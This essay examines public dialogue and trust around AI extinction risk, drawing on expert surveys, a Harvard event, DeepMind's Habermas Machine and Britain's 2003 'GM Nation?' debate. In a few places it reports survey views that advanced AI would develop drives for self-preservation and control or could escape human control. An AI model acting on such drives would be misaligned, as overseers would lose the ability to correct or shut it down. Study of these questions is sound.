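Scientists in adversarial collaborations seldom adopt their opponent's view either. About 34% of the scholars in Isch and colleagues' sample said that beliefs had shifted and 24% said they hadn't, while the rest found the question too complicated for a simple answer. None said that the results favoured their opponent. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Still, 27 of the 29 would do it again, eagerly or under the right conditions. Nearly all of them had completed their projects, so they probably had better experiences than those who gave up. They could also run an experiment with their opponents, which isn't possible for human extinction.

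### Do sceptics lack information or picture AI differently?

Most sceptics in the collaboration were generalists, and people who work on AI might respond differently. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

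The survey also partly measured vocabulary. Most respondents didn't know the term, but 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many of them must have come across the idea or worked it out without learning safety researchers' term for it.

Field also tested information directly by randomly giving each expert one of four short passages. Three discussed the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign that the experts had firm and distinct worldviews. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and it took them less than five minutes, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The collaboration is better evidence that information alone won't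 close the gap, because its sceptics had weeks to absorb the arguments.

Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI. To find the source of disagreement about existential risk, they compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments. On average, 40% of the underlying disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values.

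In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI would advance gradually enough for defences to keep up. On a different episode, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued, in effect, that nobody can guarantee the safety of a system that rewrites itself, and that humanity won't get a second chance. Both regarded extinction as unacceptable.

Koçak and colleagues summarise the wider debate as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as a product whose behaviour its makers can anticipate, while pessimists tend to see it as a process that may surprise its makers. Field used a different method and found a very similar division between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as an agent. So it might help for a mediator to ask optimists what a system would have to do before they stopped thinking of it as a tool.

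Values may still matter, because the analysis covered arguments about how dangerous AI is, and guests who agree about that can still disagree about how much danger to accept. Language models also can't ask guests what they meant, whereas a mediator could.

### The Harvard event

A public event can reach more people than an eight-week project, but it engages them far less deeply. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Soares gave a talk and then answered Kestin's objections in a two-sided conversation. Among the 89 people who completed both of Kestin and Soares's surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

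| How much people had known about the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers and people who already knew more about the subject started with similar estimates, but afterwards the newcomers tended to give higher ones. Although the evening raised concern overall, this wider gap makes it a poor example of discussion narrowing disagreement.

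Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. That is possible, but only two of the ten experts changed their answers. Even if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people who knew a great deal, there would be about a 1 in 12 chance that none of the ten did so. People also rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, and some may have called themselves newcomers because so much of it had surprised them.

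The results also don't show that the conversation caused the overall rise. Audience members had chosen to attend an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their average estimate was already about three times that of AI researchers in 2023. Part of that difference may come from the Harvard question, which told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The results include only about half of the roughly 180 attendees, and those who disliked the event may have been less willing to complete a second survey.

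The study had no control group, so some people may have changed their answers because they had thought about the question for an hour or felt they were expected to. Kestin and Soares also didn't survey the audience between the talk and the conversation, so the 13-minute talk could have produced the whole effect. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an obvious interest in showing that the event worked, though that doesn't make the figures wrong. An independent team could improve on the study by randomly assigning people to hear the talk alone or the talk with the conversation.

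### An AI that drafts common ground

Mediators can also help people who disagree to find a statement they all accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI system for this and called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

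1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a large number of possible group statements, perhaps 32.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats these rankings as votes in a simulated election and shows the group the winner, or several of the top drafts to vote on.
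5. Members write criticisms, the system produces revised statements, and the group votes again.

The election favours compromise. Suppose five people consider three statements about the most powerful AI systems: halt them, allow them after safety tests, or leave them alone. Two people prefer a halt, two prefer no restrictions, and all four have tests as their second choice. The fifth prefers tests. Tests would beat either alternative by three votes to two, although only one person ranked them first.

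In trials, participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those written by people acting as mediators, and considered them more impartial. The AI wrote each statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Groups approved of the statements more after a round of criticism, and ended up less divided on the question than they began. The results held in a sample that matched the British population. The system at first weighted minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but tended to give them more weight after the criticisms.

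These are good results, but the groups had at most five members. Tessler and colleagues, some of whom built the system, warn that in large groups it might win approval by producing bland statements with little content. They suggest using many small groups and then looking for common ground among the groups' statements.

Agreeing on a statement can be useful even if nobody's forecast changes. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 25% might both accept that companies should test powerful systems and stop if they find a serious danger. A government could base a law on that. But the two might disagree about what counts as serious as soon as a test gave an ambiguous result. People with similar differences signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, including the heads of companies that went on building more powerful AI. An organiser could find out how much participants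 agree by privately asking each of them to estimate the risk and to say what the statement would require in a few specific cases.

The machine was also designed to combine opinions fairly, not to check whether they are well informed. If all five members believed that a program can only do what its programmers tell it to, they might unanimously endorse a statement that AI can't escape human control, which would be clear and fair to their views but mistaken. Tessler and colleagues suggest giving participants an AI expert that draws on balanced, checked information. Someone would have to choose that information, a difficulty that organisers of citizens' assemblies also face when they write a briefing.

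## Does dialogue build trust, and in whom?

Two people can argue about AI at length without changing their opinions and still trust each other more afterwards. Governments and companies often hope that public dialogue will build trust in them the same way. Listening seems to improve people's opinion of the listener, but that better opinion doesn't easily extend to an institution that is free to ignore what it hears. In 2003, most people surveyed at the main meetings of Britain's national debate on genetically modified crops said they could have their say, but only 16% thought the government would take the feedback seriously.

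### Trust and trustworthiness

More trust isn't always an improvement, since people who trust a swindler would be better off trusting less. The philosopher Onora O'Neill makes this point in a talk at the Houses of Parliament, *What we don't understand about trust* (O'Neill, 2013), where she says that sensible people want to place both trust and mistrust where they are deserved. In the transcript, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls the usual aim of rebuilding trust "misconceived". She would rather people asked whether someone is trustworthy, meaning competent, honest and reliable at the task in question.

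An AI company could probably raise trust by filming its chief executive listening to worried parents. If the company's safety tests were poor, the parents would be worse off for trusting it.

Few parents could assess the tests themselves. In *The quest for trustworthiness*, O'Neill (2009) asks how patients and citizens can judge experts who have far more knowledge and power than they do. In her talk, she suggests part of an answer through the example of a shop that lets her return socks without asking questions. The shop has made itself vulnerable to her, which gives her some evidence of its good faith even if she knows nothing about making socks.

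Whom or what people are asked to trust also matters. Someone at a forum on AI might trust the researcher who answers her question and think the organisers ran the discussion fairly, but doubt the company paying for it will change anything. If the only survey question were whether she "trusts AI experts", her answer would leave out most of this.

High trust reported in a survey can also be a sign of resignation. Taylor-Gooby, in *Social Divisions of Trust*, analysed a 2003 survey of 1,363 people in Britain about GM food. Among middle-class people and graduates, those who were more sceptical of the government tended to trust it less. Among working-class people and those with less education, trust and scepticism tended to rise together, though the link was weaker. Taylor-Gooby suggests that people who feel they have no say may trust the authorities because they see no alternative. In a related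 study of attitudes to science, one participant said, "we have to trust the scientists".

### What listening achieves

The clearest evidence about trust in a speaker comes from the canvassing experiment in which good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser. But thinking better of someone on a ten-minute call is very different from trusting an institution. Similarly, the Cumbrian farmers came to trust some local scientists but not the central government.

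An institution's reputation also affects how far people trust the experts who work for it. Ipsos' *Trust In The Government Low* reports a survey in which 67% of people in Britain trusted university scientists on GM food, but 37% trusted scientists working for the government. On climate change the figures were 71% and 42%. A government scientist therefore starts a dialogue with less trust than a university scientist, however well they listen.

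Most people never attend a public dialogue, so its effect on trust depends largely on what people who weren't there think of it. Pidgeon (2004), in *Perceptions and Public Policy*, reports that 77% of respondents to the 2003 survey thought debates like the one on GM crops would be very or fairly useful for other new technologies. A later government survey, which Taylor-Gooby also cites, found that 81% favoured consulting the public about science. But about 70% thought the government didn't listen to the results, and three-quarters thought it didn't act on them.

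Many people therefore liked the idea of consultation but expected little from it. Neither survey measured whether people would trust a decision more if it resulted from a public debate. Researchers could test that by describing the same decision to everyone and randomly varying how it was said to have been made: by officials alone, by officials after a citizens' assembly, or by officials who had promised in advance to answer the assembly point by point.

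### "GM Nation?"

The British government was wary of losing public confidence again after the "mad cow" crisis, when it reassured people about beef and then had to reverse itself. By 2001 it faced a similar dispute over GM crops. Campaigners were destroying trial fields, and supermarkets had withdrawn at least one product. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, describe how the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an official advisory body, recommended a wide public debate before any decision on growing GM crops commercially. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, agreed and promised to listen to what people said.

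Malcolm Grant, who chaired the GM debate's independent steering board, wanted the debate to be better than the usual consultation, which he described in Open University's *GM* as "a sort of instruction and half-listen exercise". But suspicion began early. The Scientist's *Public debate or PR stunt?* reports that advisers called the planned budget of £250,000 "derisory" and the design a "top-down steering process". The budget later rose to £500,000, which many people still thought was too small.

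To let the public set the agenda, the organisers held nine workshops in November 2002 to find out what people wanted to discuss. Eight of these were with people who weren't already involved in the issue. The main debate ran for six weeks in June and July 2003. It included six large meetings with about 1,000 participants in total, about 40 meetings hosted mostly by local authorities, and an estimated 600 or more smaller local events. People also returned about 36,500 questionnaires on paper or online.

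Anyone could come to the meetings, so they attracted people who already cared about GM crops. Coghlan (2003) reported in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* that observers counted five opponents for every person who was neutral or in favour. Just over half of the active participants did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances.

To find out what less committed people thought, the organisers also recruited 77 members of the public. They met in ten small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject on their own, and then met again. They began with more doubts than firm opinions. By the second meeting they were more willing to accept some benefits, especially in medicine and for developing countries, but also more worried about the risks. The steering board concluded that the more people engage with GM issues, "the harder their attitudes" become.

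That fits poorly with the deficit model. But participants in Stanford's forums became more favorable to AI, so learning about a technology can evidently move people either way. The 77 chose much of their own reading, and many relied on reports from interested parties without checking the original research. They had no comparison group, so newspaper coverage that summer could have caused some of the change.

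People were much less hostile to GM food in a representative survey taken after the debate. In Ipsos' *GM Food*, 36% opposed it, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* quotes an independent assessment that the debate failed to engage the "broad mass" of people who weren't already involved, and that outright opposition was probably lower than the debate suggested.

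### What the participants trusted

The official evaluators handed out questionnaires at the six large meetings and received 620 replies. About two-thirds of the respondents had degrees, compared with about a fifth of the population (Rowe, 2008, *Analysis of a normative framework*). Their answers show that people can judge a discussion very differently from the government behind it.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
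|---|---|---|
| The way the event was run allowed me to have my say | 77.7% | 14.8% |
| The people running it were not promoting a specific view | 60.9% | 18.4% |
| There was no hidden agenda | 23.2% | 55.5% |
| It came too late to influence government policy | 79.5% | 11.1% |
| The government will take the feedback seriously | 15.9% | 71.8% |

Rowe also looked at which questions people tended to answer similarly. Answers about influence, timing and hidden agendas formed one group, and answers about having a say, having enough time and understanding the task formed another. Someone's opinion of how well the meeting was run was therefore a poor guide to whether they expected it to matter. The statistical method makes the two groups as distinct as possible, so it can't prove that the two judgements were wholly independent, but the table also supports treating them as separate.

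The evaluators gave out the questionnaires only after the meetings, so they couldn't tell whether attending had changed anyone's trust. Of the participants, 72% doubted that the government would listen, close to the 70% of the general public who said much the same in the later survey. The questions and the people were different, but the comparison gives no sign that a well-run meeting had made participants more confident in the government.

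Many participants suspected that ministers had already decided. FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003) quotes the steering board, which reported a belief that the debate was "only a camouflage". According to press reports in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*, the official evaluation found that the government's actions may have damaged the debate's credibility and fed this cynicism. Yet people were glad the debate had happened, and some hoped it would influence policy.

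### What the government did

Beckett announced the decision to Parliament on 9 March 2004. According to Hansard (2004), the official record, the government would oppose growing the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested, because trials had shown that the way farmers managed them harmed wildlife. It would accept one variety of GM maize, on condition that the company monitored herbicide use and farmers followed rules to keep GM and ordinary crops apart.

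Beckett said these rules met the public's wish for caution, strong regulation and clear labelling. That was partly true, but the small groups had also wanted proof that GM crops would benefit society and not just producers. The government's own economic study had found only small benefits from the available crops, mostly for farmers. The maize therefore failed one of the conditions that even the less hostile participants had set.

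John Whittingdale, for the opposition, asked what the point of the debate had been if the government ignored it, and said it had shown that 90% of the public opposed growing GM crops. The debate could not show this, because its participants had chosen themselves. Beckett replied that it was never meant to be a referendum. That was correct, but it didn't tell people what the debate could have changed. In a second questionnaire, 83% of participants had said they weren't clear how anyone would use the results.

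Whittingdale also quoted leaked minutes of a cabinet committee that had approved the maize about a month earlier. The committee noted that the public was "unlikely to be receptive". The minutes suggest that ministers were by then treating public opinion mainly as a problem of presentation, but don't show that they had decided before the debate.

In the end the maize was not planted, because the company pulled out (Liability Risk and Insurance, *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out*). By mid-April, Scientists for Global Responsibility saw no realistic prospect of anyone growing GM crops commercially in Britain for several years (*Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK*, 2004). Taylor-Gooby thinks the debate helped to push the government away from the course it had first preferred. That is plausible, but the wildlife trials and many shops' refusal to stock GM ingredients also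 pushed it that way. If participants did influence the outcome, the official announcement gave them little sign of it.

### A shortage of trust instead of knowledge

In 2006 Brian Wynne, who had interviewed the Cumbrian farmers, objected that institutions were using dialogue to repeat the deficit model. They had once tried to supply the knowledge the public lacked, and were now trying to supply trust in the same way, by listening. They still treated the public as the problem and did not question their own plans and assumptions. Wynne argued that an institution can't make people trust it and can take responsibility only for its own trustworthiness.

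There is good evidence that British officials thought this way. *The origins of the debate*, from the evaluators' book on "GM Nation?", describes a government preoccupied with regaining lost trust. Rowe and colleagues likewise describe a shift from treating information as the cure for public opposition to treating trust as the cure.

In *Does science communication have its goals wrong?*, Toomey and Elliott say that many science communicators who reject the deficit model still assume that if they listen humbly enough, everyone will come to agree with scientists. They point out that distrust can be justified, for example when drug companies have manipulated research for profit. They would rather give people the skills and opportunities to use science for their own purposes, even if some still disagree with scientists.

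Wynne's objection is strongest against a sponsor who would count lower trust as a failure, whatever the reason. Suppose an AI company holds a forum, and participants discover that it releases models before its safety team has finished testing them. They ought to leave trusting the company less. The forum would have worked well for the public, but if the company held it to improve its reputation, it would probably not hold another.

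The best reply to Wynne is that an exchange can earn trust if it can change a decision. A government that commits to a real choice before it hears from the public is like O'Neill's shop, because it may have to give up what it wanted. It doesn't have to follow every recommendation, but it could promise to publish its current plan, say which parts are still open, and publicly explain why it rejected any proposal. People could then check whether it had kept its word.

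On this view, "GM Nation?" gave participants a fair hearing but no clear way to affect the decision. Holding the debate earlier would have helped, and so would telling participants what evidence or arguments could lead ministers to refuse the maize.

Even a dialogue that changes decisions gives people reason to believe only that its sponsor listens, not that the sponsor is competent. An AI company could adopt every recommendation from a citizens' assembly and still lose control of a system because its engineers made a mistake.

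### Companies that build, warn and consult

AI companies build systems that their leaders warn could be catastrophic, and some of these companies also pay for forums on how the systems should behave. People often find a warning more believable when it seems to go against the speaker's interest, so a company that says its product may be dangerous can look candid. But the company may also gain from the warning, by seeming uniquely responsible or by encouraging rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

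Critics use the term "participation-washing" for exercises that appear to share power while the organiser keeps control of the decisions. An organiser can do this without lying, because they may sincerely want to hear from people and still give them no say in important decisions.

Some of the companies' statements are open to this criticism. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed 75 documents about safety from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected up to July 2025. It found that the companies often called for governments, users and civil society to take part, but kept for themselves the power to set priorities. They also spread responsibility widely without making clear who would answer for actual harm.

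For example, OpenAI wrote in one document that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say in how AI develops further". It then said that releasing its systems gradually had helped bring people into the conversation, because they could try the technology themselves. People do learn a lot from using a chatbot and can discuss it more sensibly afterwards. But they joined this conversation only after OpenAI had decided to build and release the product. Customers who dislike it can complain or stop using it, and neither gives them much say over whether the company trains a more powerful one.

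De and colleagues studied what companies wrote, so they can't show how much the companies listened in private. The companies say that feedback changes their products. OpenAI said it made continuous improvements as it released systems to more people. Google said it listened to users, experts and representatives of affected communities, and improved its AI in response. These claims are too general for an outsider to tell which changes came from the public and which the companies would have made anyway.

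Anthropic used principles from the public in a more specific way, but only in an experimental model. None of these examples concerned whether to build a more dangerous system, which is the decision that matters most for extinction risk.

Google said in one document that leaving companies to set the standards for certain contentious uses of AI "would be undemocratic". But it also said that self-regulation, or regulation shared with government, worked best in the vast majority of cases. The dispute is therefore over who decides which cases are exceptions.

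### Whom do people trust to speak about AI risk?

In the Quinnipiac poll, only about a quarter of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. The question was about trust in general, so someone could distrust a chief executive's promises and still believe the same person's warnings. However, the conservatives in Engagious's tests found such warnings unconvincing.

Figures on GM food suggest that independent researchers might be trusted more. In the government survey that Taylor-Gooby cites, trust in scientists varied with who funded them. People who trusted scientists funded by medical charities outnumbered those who didn't by 44 percentage points. For scientists funded by environmental groups, the margin was 13 points. More people distrusted than trusted scientists funded by government, by 27 points, and those funded by industry, by 33. The survey was done in Britain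 more than twenty years ago, and AI may be different. But many of the people who know most about advanced AI work in industry, so if the pattern holds, the best-informed speakers will often be among the least trusted.

Leaving a company may help a researcher earn trust. Giving up a job in order to issue a warning is some evidence of sincerity, but it is not evidence that the forecast is right. A former employee may also have a grievance or a new organisation to promote.

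Independent experts also have to make themselves understood. *Public engagement with AI*, a post on the blog Making Science Public, describes following AI researchers online and mostly not understanding them. When these researchers discuss "alignment", they often mean specific mathematical problems, while other people take it to mean making AI good or safe in some general way. A member of the public may come away from a friendly conversation with such an expert trusting them for reasons that have little to do with the expert's work.

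People in that position can still check some things for themselves, such as who pays the expert, whether earlier predictions came true, and whether a company kept its last promise about testing. They can also ask for institutions that don't require them to trust any one speaker. In the 2003 survey on GM food, 79% of respondents wanted regulators separate from the government. Similarly, most Americans now want independent safety standards for AI companies.
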